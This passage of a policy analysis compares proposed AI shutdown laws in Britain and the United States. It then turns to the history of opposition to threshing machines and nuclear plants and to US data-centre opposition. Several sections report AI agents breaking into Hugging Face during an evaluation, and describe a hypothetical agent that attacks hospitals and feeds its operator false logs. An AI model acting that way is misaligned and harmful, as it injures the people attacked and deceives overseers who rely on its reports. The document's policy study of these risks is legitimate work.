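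| Who orders | Secretary of State | Ministers | Secretary of Homeland Security | The company |
| Who acts | Data centre operator | Developer, in Britain or abroad | Company offering the model | Company selling the model |
| What stops | An AI system or a whole data centre | Nothing directly; sanctions for refusal | One account, all users or the whole model | The model |
| How fast | After as much notice as possible | No emergency procedure described | As soon as practicable | When the company chooses |
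| Appeal | High Court | Probably left to later regulations | To DHS within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | None needed |
| Latest known status | Government rejected a kill switch in September | Tabled on 19 October; further regulations to follow | In committee in late November | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |

A British minister could use the shutdown power in response to a risk, while the American Secretary would have to wait for an incident. This difference may be smaller than it seems, because the American bill would count an AI system hiding its actions from monitoring as an incident, even if the system had not yet harmed anyone.

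### Would H.R. 9917 have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu claims in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind both that attack and the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the bill fits both cases badly. The timing may explain this, since the text released by Lieu's office is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

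A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, which the company called an internal evaluation in a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). DHS could argue that the attack still counts, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were outside any environment OpenAI controlled. This reading seems sensible, because the exclusion is presumably meant to let developers provoke bad behaviour safely. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the test was still running throughout the attack.

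The revenue threshold is another obstacle. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never sold, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in 2026 and so had earned nothing in 2025. If each model must meet the threshold on its own, neither of these did. On a broader reading, OpenAI would be a covered company because of its older models, and DHS could give it orders about any system that had cost enough to develop. The bill does not make clear which reading is correct. On the narrow reading, every new model would be exempt until at least the January after its release, and developers often replace their best model sooner than that.

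DHS could fix the revenue problem by rule, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology. It cannot change the definition of a covered incident, so only Congress could narrow the testing exclusion. Congress could, for example, end the exclusion as soon as a test affects anyone outside the company.

Even if the law had applied, an order would probably have come too late. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after the company stopped the last known version of the research model. The duty to maintain a working shutdown might have helped more, since OpenAI needed ten days to find everything that was running.

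The bill does not clearly cover the Anthropic case either, because a jailbreak that has not yet done damage may not count as a covered incident. Officials feared that people would misuse Fable 5, but nobody had lost control of it and it had not caused deaths or large losses. The Commerce Department would probably still have had to rely on export law.

### Objections and replies

The case against a British kill switch, summed up by the phrase in Hale's title, is that models would still run elsewhere, especially in the United States. Andrea Miotti, head of ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, argues that the government could at least stop attacks launched from British data centres, or the development of dangerous AI in Britain. He is right about those cases, and the government is right that a British order could not remove a system with copies in Virginia. But a worldwide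 shutdown would also require switching off the British copies, and ministers would need a legal power to order that.

Smith worries that Britain will lose access to good models. She cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. She is criticising the government's amendment, which includes inspections and tests. An emergency power might deter developers less because it would not affect ordinary releases, though data centres would have to pay for the equipment and exercises.

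Paul objected that Kennedy's mandate was too open-ended. He said AI will be in search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could delay action. He calls his bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

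The thresholds in H.R. 9917 address most of Paul's objection, since no doctor's surgery earns $500 million from an AI model. But the bill also covers companies whose products incorporate a frontier model, so a very large supplier of medical software could still receive a shutdown order. The bill seems to allow for this. When writing the rules, DHS would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Most customers could manage with an older model after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, so such a fallback is a realistic way to limit the damage.

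Supporters also argue that a shutdown duty would not hold back innovation. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* argues that federal rules would not stop companies from developing useful products. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that backs the bill, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast. This may slightly overstate the benefit of the controls, but they would probably add little cost for a company as large as OpenAI, which is already building its own tool for stopping many agents at once.

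The risk that the government would abuse this power is harder to dismiss. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. In June the same administration stopped Anthropic's models on doubtful legal grounds. H.R. 9917 would at least require an incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and it would allow for court review. The export rules did not clearly guarantee any of these.

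One weakness in these safeguards is that DHS can find a loss-of-control scenario whenever an AI system pursues a goal that nobody intended, even if it does no harm. A coding assistant that cheated on a customer's task might qualify. A hostile administration could therefore find an incident at almost any developer, though it would still have to defend a full shutdown as proportionate.

A company could ask DHS to reconsider the order, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. DHS would have five days to reply, and if it didn't, the request would count as refused. The company's model could therefore stay off for up to a week before the company got an answer, and longer if it went to court, unless the judges suspended the order.

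For the largest companies, on the other hand, the penalties may be too small. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day:

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion a year

A company earning more than that from a model would lose more revenue each day by obeying than it would pay in fines for refusing. For a company that had just reached the $500 million threshold, the fine would be about 15 times its daily revenue from the model. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which a large company might fear more than the fine.

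Kennedy's bill avoids government abuse by leaving the switch with the developer, but the developer may not use it. OpenAI's staff could already have stopped the test when they let it continue after the alert of 27 June, so a law requiring a switch would have made no difference.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further than any of these objections. Its title is hard to square with H.R. 9917, because the developers the bill covers can already switch off the models they run themselves. A switch can cause harm if an intruder gains control of it or if a hospital depends on the model, but both dangers exist without the bill.

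### California's veto and its new panel

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to be able to shut down every copy they controlled. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. H.R. 9917 has the same $100 million threshold and is open to the same objection, since a smaller model built for hacking might do more damage than a large general one.

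Newsom reopened the question in September 2026 by ordering a panel of experts to consider a kill switch, but no company has to build one yet. Congress may also limit what California can do. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill with sponsors from both parties, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A shutdown requirement alone might still be allowed, but a duty to report the incidents that call for a shutdown probably would not. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, and that Lieu would reject any bill that stopped states from going beyond federal standards.

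### No fast legal route to the power supply

H.R. 9917 would let DHS give orders only to companies that offer large models, and Kennedy's bill would give the government no power to order a shutdown. Neither bill would help officials get a utility to disconnect a building. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow that an AI system had escaped its deployer's control, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut its power. If the private firms involved refused to act, the realistic option would be to go to court.

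They identify five failure modes for such an order, including the difficulty of physically finding the AI, backup power that keeps the site running, and legal and institutional uncertainties. These problems would make one another worse. A court can hardly order a utility to disconnect a building that nobody has identified, and while lawyers settled who could give the order, the building's staff might arrange more fuel for the generators.

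Colgan and colleagues leave aside an emergency that threatens civilisation, because officials might then quickly disregard legal obstacles. The gap in the law matters most when a system is harmful enough to need stopping but not so alarming that a utility would break the law to stop it. Known incidents have been of this milder kind, so it seems the more useful case to plan for.

They also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This is slightly unfair to H.R. 9917, which would require a company to have a working way to shut its system down and would send inspectors to check that it had complied with an order. The criticism does apply to anything the company does not control, including the building, the network and the electricity supply. Sobel's amendment comes closer to answering the criticism, because it would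 require British data centres to install equipment and practise using it.

### The colocation scenario under each proposal

A scenario from Colgan and colleagues is a good test of the bills. In it, a mid-sized firm's adapted agent breaks into hospitals and utilities from a colocation data centre. The agent extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, adapts faster than the people defending against it, and keeps the firm unaware with false logs.

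If investigators traced the agent to the right building in the United States while H.R. 9917 was in force, DHS could not give the firm running it an order, because the firm probably earns far less than $500 million from the agent and may not offer it to anyone else. DHS could give an order to the developer that licensed the original model, but the developer does not control the firm's copy. Shutting down the developer's own service would cut off its other customers and leave the agent running. The bill would not cover the building's owner either, because the owner only rents out space and power.

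DHS could prepare for this by widening the definition of a covered company in advance, since it could not easily write a new rule while the agent was attacking hospitals. The bill tells DHS to consider how developers make their weights available, which would be a natural reason to include firms that run licensed copies. But DHS would also have to consider the burden on small businesses.

Kennedy's bill might do better with copies of a model that a developer licenses to others. Its duty would apply to selling a model, so the developer might have to build a switch into those copies. The developer would still need to learn that something was wrong, and the firm's false logs would give it no reason to act.

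If the data centre were in Leeds and Sobel's amendment were law, the Secretary of State could go directly to its operator. An attack on hundreds of organisations, including hospitals, would probably count as a catastrophic risk to essential services. The operator would have the equipment and practice to shut down the firm's machines without the firm's help, but it might have to cut off other customers if it could not isolate those machines. The hospitals and utilities would also have to cancel any access the agent had gained, because switching off its machines would not do that.

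The British government's amendment would be less useful once the attack had begun. Inspectors might have tested the original model before the firm licensed it, but the firm later adapted it for cyber operations, and tests of the earlier version might not have revealed the danger.

Congress could fill much of this gap by letting DHS order a data centre operator to disconnect particular machines, with a quick court review afterwards. For that to work, operators would need to rehearse the disconnection, as Sobel proposed for Britain, and the order would have to cover backup power as well as the grid supply.

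## How opposition to a technology forms: the Swing riots and the Wyhl nuclear site

Whether Britain or the United States passes a shutdown law will depend partly on how many voters want one. Opponents of a technology can also try to stop it locally before it is built, as opponents of data centres in the United States are now doing. Researchers have studied two older movements in unusual detail. In 1830 English farm workers began destroying threshing machines, and in 1975 winegrowers in south-west Germany occupied the building site of a nuclear power station. The British government crushed the farm workers' movement within months, but the winegrowers won after about ten years.

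### Threshing machines and winter wages

Threshing loosens grain from its husk. English labourers did it by hand with a flail, mostly in winter, when it provided up to half of their income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and a water-powered one about ten times. After 1810 the machines became cheaper and more reliable, and more farmers bought them.

In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to break threshing machines. The unrest spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 incidents, among them arson, robbery and threatening letters, some signed by an invented "Captain Swing". The rioters attacked 514 of the machines in the second half of 1830 alone. They also complained of a poor harvest and of landowners enclosing much of the common land where labourers had once kept a cow or a few sheep.

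Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to measure how much of the unrest threshing machines had caused. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements, either for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers listing their customers. They added machines mentioned in official farming surveys, then compared the locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one or more.

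That comparison could mislead. Farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine, for example, which would hide part of the effect. So Caprettini and Voth looked for something that influenced whether farmers bought machines but had no other connection with riots, and they chose the soil. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soil because heavy clay held too much water. Allowing for other differences, a parish entirely on light soil had 0.034 more recorded machines than one entirely on clay, and 0.218 more riots:

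0.218 ÷ 0.034 = 6.4 riots for each extra recorded machine

Taken literally, this is hard to believe, but most machines never appeared in an advertisement. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those (11%) had advertised one. If the newspapers caught about 11% of machines everywhere, the effect of each real machine was nearer:

6.4 × 0.11 = 0.7 riots

That is still a large effect, since the average parish had 0.3 riots. The method works only if soil affected riots only through the machines. Caprettini and Voth found that soil made no difference to unrest before 1830, and that parishes on light and heavy soil had similar occupations, population density and spending on poor relief. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that the machines caused riots, though the number they caused is much less certain.

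About three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riot. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the more distant half, presumably because labourers could leave for a job in town. The link was also weaker where landowners had enclosed less of the common land. The findings on towns and enclosure are more tentative, because the soil method did not work well on the smaller groups of parishes.

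Most of the parishes that rioted, on the other hand, had no recorded machine:

With a recorded machine: 5.3% of parishes × 26.1% = 1.4% of all parishes

Without one: 94.7% of parishes × 13.6% = 12.9% of all parishes

Many of the second group must have had machines that no newspaper mentioned. Others rioted over wages or tithes, or because their neighbours had.

### From one parish to the next

Neighbouring parishes may riot at about the same time because they are equally poor, even if riots don't spread between them. To distinguish the two explanations, Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, recorded the date and place of 2,818 riots over 40 weeks. A parish's poverty hardly changes from one week to the next, so they compared each parish with itself in different weeks and checked whether it was more likely to riot just after its neighbours had.

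It was. One extra riot within 10 km raised the expected number of riots in a parish the following week by 0.0029, which is more than half the weekly average of 0.0054. The average parish had 34 neighbours within that distance, so each riot led to:

0.0029 × 34 = 0.10 further riots in the next week

This is an average over the whole period. In the middle weeks, the effect on each neighbour was about 0.05:

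0.05 × 34 = 1.7 further riots

Once each riot leads to more than one other riot, unrest grows like an epidemic. The riots peaked in late November and had largely ended by February.

News of the riots seems to have travelled mainly by word of mouth. Parishes near a fair had more riots in the week after it, but mostly when there had already been riots near the fair. At a fair in Norwich on 27 November 1830, people apparently heard that the authorities had made concessions, and two days later rioting broke out in several parishes around the city. Most labourers could not read, and living near a coach stop or a town with a newspaper made no measurable difference.

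Local organisers probably mattered too. Riots spread more easily to parishes that had recently sent petitions to Parliament on subjects such as slavery, and Aidt and colleagues take these petitions as a sign of local activists. The evidence is indirect, and petitions tended to come from larger places, where news might have spread faster anyway.

Arrests reduced rioting in the same parish the following week but had no measurable effect in neighbouring parishes. People seem to have copied the riots they heard about without much regard to what happened to the rioters.

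Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021) estimate in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* that this spread of unrest more than tripled the direct effect of changes in local conditions. Anyone who had counted the aggrieved labourers in the summer of 1830 would therefore have badly underestimated the unrest to come.

### What the rioters and the Luddites won

Local authorities reacted slowly, partly because they depended on volunteers who often sympathised with the rioters. A new government took office in November 1830 and arrested 2,000 people within a month. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, and the government carried out 19 of them. Aidt and colleagues think repression was only one reason the riots ended. Many parishes had few targets left to attack, and spring would soon bring farm work.

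The state had treated the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, more harshly from early on. Not all of them objected to new technology. The knitters of Nottinghamshire worked on frames of a type more than two centuries old, and wanted employers to stop cutting pay, making shoddy stockings and hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. But in Yorkshire, the skilled men who finished woollen cloth wanted to get rid of the machines that were replacing them. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. The House of Lords rejected a bill that would have met some of the knitters' demands.

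The Swing rioters may have achieved more than this. Caprettini and Voth reported in the abstract of *Rage Against the Machines*, the working-paper version of their study, that the adoption of new technology and the number of patents fell for decades in the areas that had rioted. They left this claim out of the published article, so it deserves less weight than the rest. *The Diffusion of Social Unrest*, a blog post about the research by Aidt and his co-authors, cites evidence that the riots helped persuade Parliament to pass the Great Reform Act of 1832. The act extended the vote, though to very few farm labourers.

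### Winegrowers and cooling towers

The winegrowing villages of the Kaiserstuhl hills lie across the Rhine from the French region of Alsace. In the early 1970s the government of Baden-Württemberg planned to industrialise the valley and power it with nuclear energy. The regional utility, Badenwerk, first chose a site at Breisach, south of the hills. Winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would form fog and block the sun, leaving their grapes with too little sugar for good wine. *Geschichte und Heimat* (Engels, 2003) explains that many were especially bitter because they had just spent heavily, with the state's encouragement, on rebuilding their vineyards for modern machinery.

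Two friends, an electrician and a winegrower, took weather reports from village to village and explained the danger. In the winegrower's village, 1,021 of the 1,090 voters signed an objection to the plant, as did 889 of the 891 in the electrician's (Milder, in *Lokaler Protest*). The government postponed the Breisach plant, but in July 1973 it emerged that Badenwerk now wanted to build at Wyhl, 20 km downstream. Walter Mossmann, a songwriter and campaigner, described the new plan as four 1,300 MW reactors, which would have made the plant the largest nuclear power station in the world (Mossmann (1975), in *Environmentalists Protest the Construction of a Nuclear Power Plant in Wyhl (1975)*).

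Wyhl's mayor had volunteered the site. He told the village's 2,700 people that the plant would bring jobs and enough tax revenue for an indoor swimming pool, clubhouses and roads. On 12 January 1975, 55% of voters in the village chose to sell the land to Badenwerk. The state had already announced that it would expropriate the land if they refused. The neighbouring villages, which had no vote, were united against the plant.

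Officials made the conflict worse by the way they treated objectors. To show that a nuclear plant would not harm fishing, an expert brought pictures of fish caught near an existing plant, and fishermen in the audience noticed that the fish had ulcers. At the public hearing in July 1974, the official in charge skipped topics and gave many people no chance to speak. The opponents walked out, and some came back carrying a black coffin marked "Democracy". Milder argues that concern about democracy could at times overshadow concern about the reactor. Concern about democracy probably also gave people who did not grow grapes a reason to join.

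A few days after the hearing, people in Baden learned that a German company planned a lead works at Marckolsheim, in Alsace, 2 km from Wyhl. In August, 21 groups from both sides of the river announced that they would occupy both sites if building began. Opponents of a planned reactor at Kaiseraugst, in Switzerland, had held a week-long trial occupation of its site in December 1973. The Alsatians and Germans occupied the Marckolsheim site in September 1974, and nearby villages took turns guarding it. The company gave up the site the following January.

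### Nine months on the building site

Badenwerk started work at Wyhl in February 1975. On the morning of 18 February some 300 people, most of them middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, walked onto the site and stopped every machine within an hour, according to Milder's article for the Environment & Society Portal. The participants had been threatening an occupation for six months, but they liked to call it spontaneous. Engels points out that they had a legal reason to do so, since it helped them answer the charge that they had planned to break the law.

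Two days later the police removed about 150 people, using water cannon. National television showed film of this the following week. Hans Filbinger, the state's Christian Democratic premier, blamed outside agitators, but viewers could see that the police were dragging away farmers. By the time the film aired, the opponents had retaken the site. About 25,000 people demonstrated there on 23 February, by Engels's figure, although the University of Freiburg's *The Protest against the Nuclear Power Plant in Wyhl* gives 30,000. Some broke through the police line, perhaps because many of the officers were local and disliked the task. The police did not try to clear the site again, and the occupation lasted about nine months.

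Students and scientists from Freiburg had supported the villagers for years, and sympathisers now came from all over West Germany, some with quite different aims. A communist group in Freiburg had mocked the winegrowers' first tractor protest as too meek, but communists praised the movement once it began occupying land, which looked more like class struggle. The Young European Federalists liked the co-operation across the Rhine. Milder thinks such groups came because they saw a new way to pursue their own goals, not because they had become environmentalists. The farmers accepted their help without adopting their politics. When Filbinger called the plant's opponents communists, they called him a "black communist", black being his party's colour.

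### Nine years of delay

The courts and politicians took until 1984 to settle the matter. Most of the dates below come from *Ein Meilenstein der Umweltbewegung* (2024), an article in the state archive's *Archivnachrichten*.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| March 1975 | The administrative court in Freiburg orders a temporary halt to construction |
| January 1976 | The state and the plant's builders agree to pause work, commission more studies and drop legal action against the occupiers, who give up illegal protest |
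| March 1977 | The Freiburg court rules that the building permit is unlawful |
| 1982 | A higher court in Mannheim allows construction |
| 1984 | Filbinger's successor, Lothar Späth, says the state no longer needs the plant |

The opponents won in court in 1977 because of faults in the plant's design. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, the court said public opposition had not influenced its ruling. The opponents lost on appeal, so Badenwerk could have built the plant from 1982 onward.

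The opponents had gained time, however. Filbinger had warned that without nuclear power the state's lights would go out within a few years, but they stayed on. Engels concludes that the delay lasted until West Germany's whole nuclear programme was in trouble. If the state had badly needed electricity in 1984, it might well have built the plant. The occupation was probably necessary to stop the plant but may not have been sufficient.

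### Why France built its reactors

Opponents of nuclear power made similar arguments in different countries but had very different results. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, attributes this to differences between political systems. A system is open if parties, parliament and official hearings give new groups a way to influence policy. It is strong if the government can carry out its policies, which is easier when power is centralised, the state controls the industry and courts rarely interfere.

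| Country | Open to opponents? | Able to carry out policy? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Parties took up the issue and changed policy |
| United States | Yes | No | Hearings and lawsuits delayed plants and raised their cost |
| West Germany | No | No | Occupations and lawsuits delayed plants |
| France | No | Yes | The programme went ahead with little delay |

Wyhl fits the West German row well. All the main parties supported nuclear power, so opponents had no main party to vote for and occupied the site instead. But the government could not simply override the courts.

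In France, a single state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), built a standard design repeatedly with the government's full support, connecting 58 large reactors to the grid between 1977 and 1999. Kitschelt's explanation is persuasive, but he had only one country for each combination of openness and strength, so he could not easily separate the effect of the political system from that of France's other differences, such as its shortage of coal and oil.

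The Rhine valley is a closer comparison, because some of the same people campaigned on both banks. Jean-Jacques Rettig, an Alsatian teacher, read about a planned nuclear plant at Fessenheim in July 1970. He, his wife and four other families then started a committee against it, before the campaign at Breisach began. More than a thousand people joined the committee's silent march in April 1971, but EDF built the plant anyway and ran it until 2020. The same cross-border alliance defeated the lead works at Marckolsheim, also in France. The French government seems to have cared much less about a German company's factory than about its own energy programme.

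### Which conditions mattered

In both the Swing riots and the Wyhl protests, the first people to object expected to lose income. But local harm does not always produce opposition, since some parishes with threshing machines stayed quiet. It also matters who benefits. The voters of Wyhl, who would have lived closest to the reactors, accepted them in return for jobs and tax revenue, while neighbouring villages faced the same fog and would have got little of the money. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems need to protect people who lose out from new technology. Compensation might therefore prevent some opposition, provided it reaches everyone who is harmed. The harm was also harder to see at Fessenheim, because EDF cooled the plant with canal water and did not need the towers that worried the German winegrowers.

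Fairs, friendships and village committees let people hear about a protest from someone they trusted. These ties help explain why opposition grew quickly in some places, but not whether it succeeded. The Fessenheim committee had the same friendships across the river as the Germans did, but it lost. Lacking such ties may affect the outcome more. Visitors to Wyhl tried to repeat its occupation at Brokdorf and Grohnde in northern Germany, without the years of preparation that had gone into the original. Both attempts ended in violent clashes with the police, and both plants ran until the end of 2021.

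A building site gives opponents somewhere to meet and something to stop, but the police also know where to expect them. By the time of the Brokdorf protests, the police had learned from Wyhl how to defend a site. In July 1977 a police grenade killed a man during a large demonstration at the Superphénix reactor site at Creys-Malville in France, and construction continued. The Swing rioters did not depend on one site. Arson and other acts that needed only a few people spread about twice as readily as large incidents such as machine-breaking, which required a crowd and a machine to attack.

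Allies with other motives brought the Wyhl protest more people and publicity than a few villages could have produced alone. They also gave Filbinger an excuse to dismiss the protest as the work of extremists, but his attempt failed, mainly because the farmers were plainly in charge. The Swing riots spread across England with no sign of national leadership, so a movement can grow without outside allies. It may be much less likely to win without them, although the rioters' violence would have put off many potential supporters anyway.

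The opponents of Wyhl could also appeal to people with the power to stop the plant. A court could suspend the permit, and later the premier could drop the plant. Fewer people had such power in France. Residents of Plogoff, in Brittany, fought a planned nuclear plant for years. They did not need a sympathetic court, because François Mitterrand had promised as a candidate to drop the plant, and he cancelled it soon after he was elected president in 1981.

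Opponents also did better before a plant started. Wyhl and Plogoff never opened, while Fessenheim ran for 43 years despite protests that had begun before construction. Even a finished plant could still be stopped. In 1978 Austrian voters narrowly decided against starting the completed nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, before anyone had begun to rely on its electricity, and it never produced any power.

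### Cases that nobody remembers

Wyhl is famous partly because its opponents won. Engels describes how students, film-makers and social scientists recorded the protest as a historic event while it was still going on. A failed campaign against an ordinary power station would have attracted far fewer of them. Someone who studies only places like Wyhl will find angry farmers, close-knit villages and a visible site, but won't learn how often those conditions existed without leading to successful opposition.

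Caprettini and Voth avoided this mistake within England by including every parish they had data for, 86% of which had no Swing riots. A similar study of nuclear power would start with a list of all the sites that utilities considered, including those where nobody objected and those that utilities quietly abandoned because they expected opposition. The abandoned sites would be hard to trace, but leaving them out would make opposition look weaker than it was.

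Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* compares anti-nuclear movements in 18 mostly wealthy countries before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Kolb finds that their effect on nuclear programmes depended on public opinion, divisions among political leaders, political institutions and how achievable the movement's goals were. Which of these conditions mattered varied with what the movement wanted, so conditions that help people block one building may not help them change a country's policy.

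## Opposition to data centres in the United States, 2024 to 2026

Like the winegrowers at Wyhl, most Americans who oppose data centres began by opposing one planned near their homes. At first, residents' groups fought these projects separately, mostly over local planning decisions. By late 2026, New York and Texas had announced pauses in permits for new sites, and data centres had become an issue in the elections for Congress.

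### From Memphis to Port Washington

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the national movement largely to Memphis. Black-led groups there, such as Memphis Community Against Pollution, objected to pollution from xAI's data centre and to the lack of public oversight. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, an early survey of the opposition, found at least 142 activist groups in 24 states. Their concerns included electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space.

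In November 2025, critics of data centres did well in elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia, where candidates had campaigned on rising electricity bills, but no exit poll yet showed whether data centres had influenced the vote (Fortune, 2025). The link was clearer in Stokes County, North Carolina, where primary voters in 2026 removed two county commissioners who had approved a zoning measure days earlier, according to Heatmap.

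The first ballot test of 2026 came in Port Washington, a small city in Wisconsin. The developer Vantage was planning a $15 billion campus there for OpenAI and Oracle, on 670 acres (270 hectares), according to Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures*. Opponents proposed requiring the city to get voters' approval for any tax incremental district worth or costing more than about $10 million. In such a district, a Wisconsin city pays for roads and pipes in advance and recovers the cost from the extra property tax that the development brings.

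The measure passed in April by 2,710 votes to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). There were few enough voters that a local group could hope to reach most of them in person. In *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*, Krawczyk (2026) calls the vote a response to unwanted construction. The rule covers districts the city has not yet approved, so it probably came too late to stop the campus that provoked it, but it lets residents veto the city's help for the next one.

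That month, somebody fired several shots into the home of Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson and left a note reading "no data centers". Bisnow reports that the city's leaders had just approved a rezoning for a data centre by six votes to two.

Early results in June showed voters in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, backing a permanent ban on data centres, the first in California (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). The Los Angeles Times (2026) lists three other nearby cities with temporary moratoriums and a fourth, Alhambra, that has banned data centres in its zoning code.

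### How many projects has opposition stopped?

Most of the widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI research firm 10a Labs.

| Period | Value of projects blocked or delayed |
|---|---|
| Two years covered by its early survey | $64 billion |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | About $130 billion (at least 75 projects) |

The 2025 figure comes from The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026), and the latest one from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active groups rose from 396 to 833 in those three months.

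These figures probably overstate how much building the opposition has prevented. In the early survey, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed the other $46 billion, so 72% of the total might still go ahead. In its free summary for 2026, Data Center Watch doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones or explain how it decides that opposition caused a delay. It sells the project-level data in a longer report, which companies have more reason to buy if they think opposition is a serious threat.

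Projects also run late for other reasons. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated in February that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 might be late, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*. The firm blamed power shortages and permit problems as well as local opposition.

The dollar values are a poor guide to size. Ballotpedia gives the Port Washington campus a capacity of 3.5 GW. At the $50 billion per gigawatt that AI capacity costs with its chips, it would come to:

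3.5 × $50 billion = $175 billion

The announced $15 billion must therefore leave out most of the chips or cover only part of the campus. Adding such figures could mix the cost of buildings alone with the cost of fully equipped sites.

Capacity is a better measure, and it makes the effect look much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, while 38 GW is due to start running by 2027. The delayed capacity is about 6% of that. Both counts could be right if Data Center Watch includes projects that developers dropped or delayed because of protests, and Tom's Hardware counts only projects delayed by formal bans.

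### New York, Texas and other states

Legislators filed more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

On 14 July New York became the first state to impose a halt. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops state permits for new large data centres for up to a year while regulators write standards on energy, water and the environment, according to AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026). CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* reports that the halt applies to sites on the scale of 50 MW and ends once the standards are final. The order affects $10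 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). New York was giving up less than some states would because, as AP notes, the largest data centres had mostly gone elsewhere.

A halt in Texas would matter much more. GLJ Research estimates that the state has roughly a quarter of the US capacity due by 2030, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data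 centers* reports that Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only". She promised a moratorium on construction and defeated him in November.

Oregon has paused certain permits too. In Ohio, campaigners wanted a statewide vote on banning data centres that need at least 25 MW. MultiState reports that they had to collect 413,488 valid signatures by 1 July. The proposal did not qualify for the 2026 ballot, but the group Conserve Ohio is still collecting signatures to change the state constitution.

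### The vote on 3 November

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local contests in the election, according to Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections (Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026)). Voters approved 27 restrictions and rejected 13 measures that would have allowed or endorsed data centres. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) is therefore slightly wrong to say that voters passed more than 40 measures restricting data centres.

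| What the 40 results did | Number |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 |
| Banned some, such as the largest | 12 |
| Stopped development for six months | 3 |
| Added zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Refused rezoning, permission to use land or a town's negotiating terms | 6 |
| Gave advice that does not bind officials | 9 |

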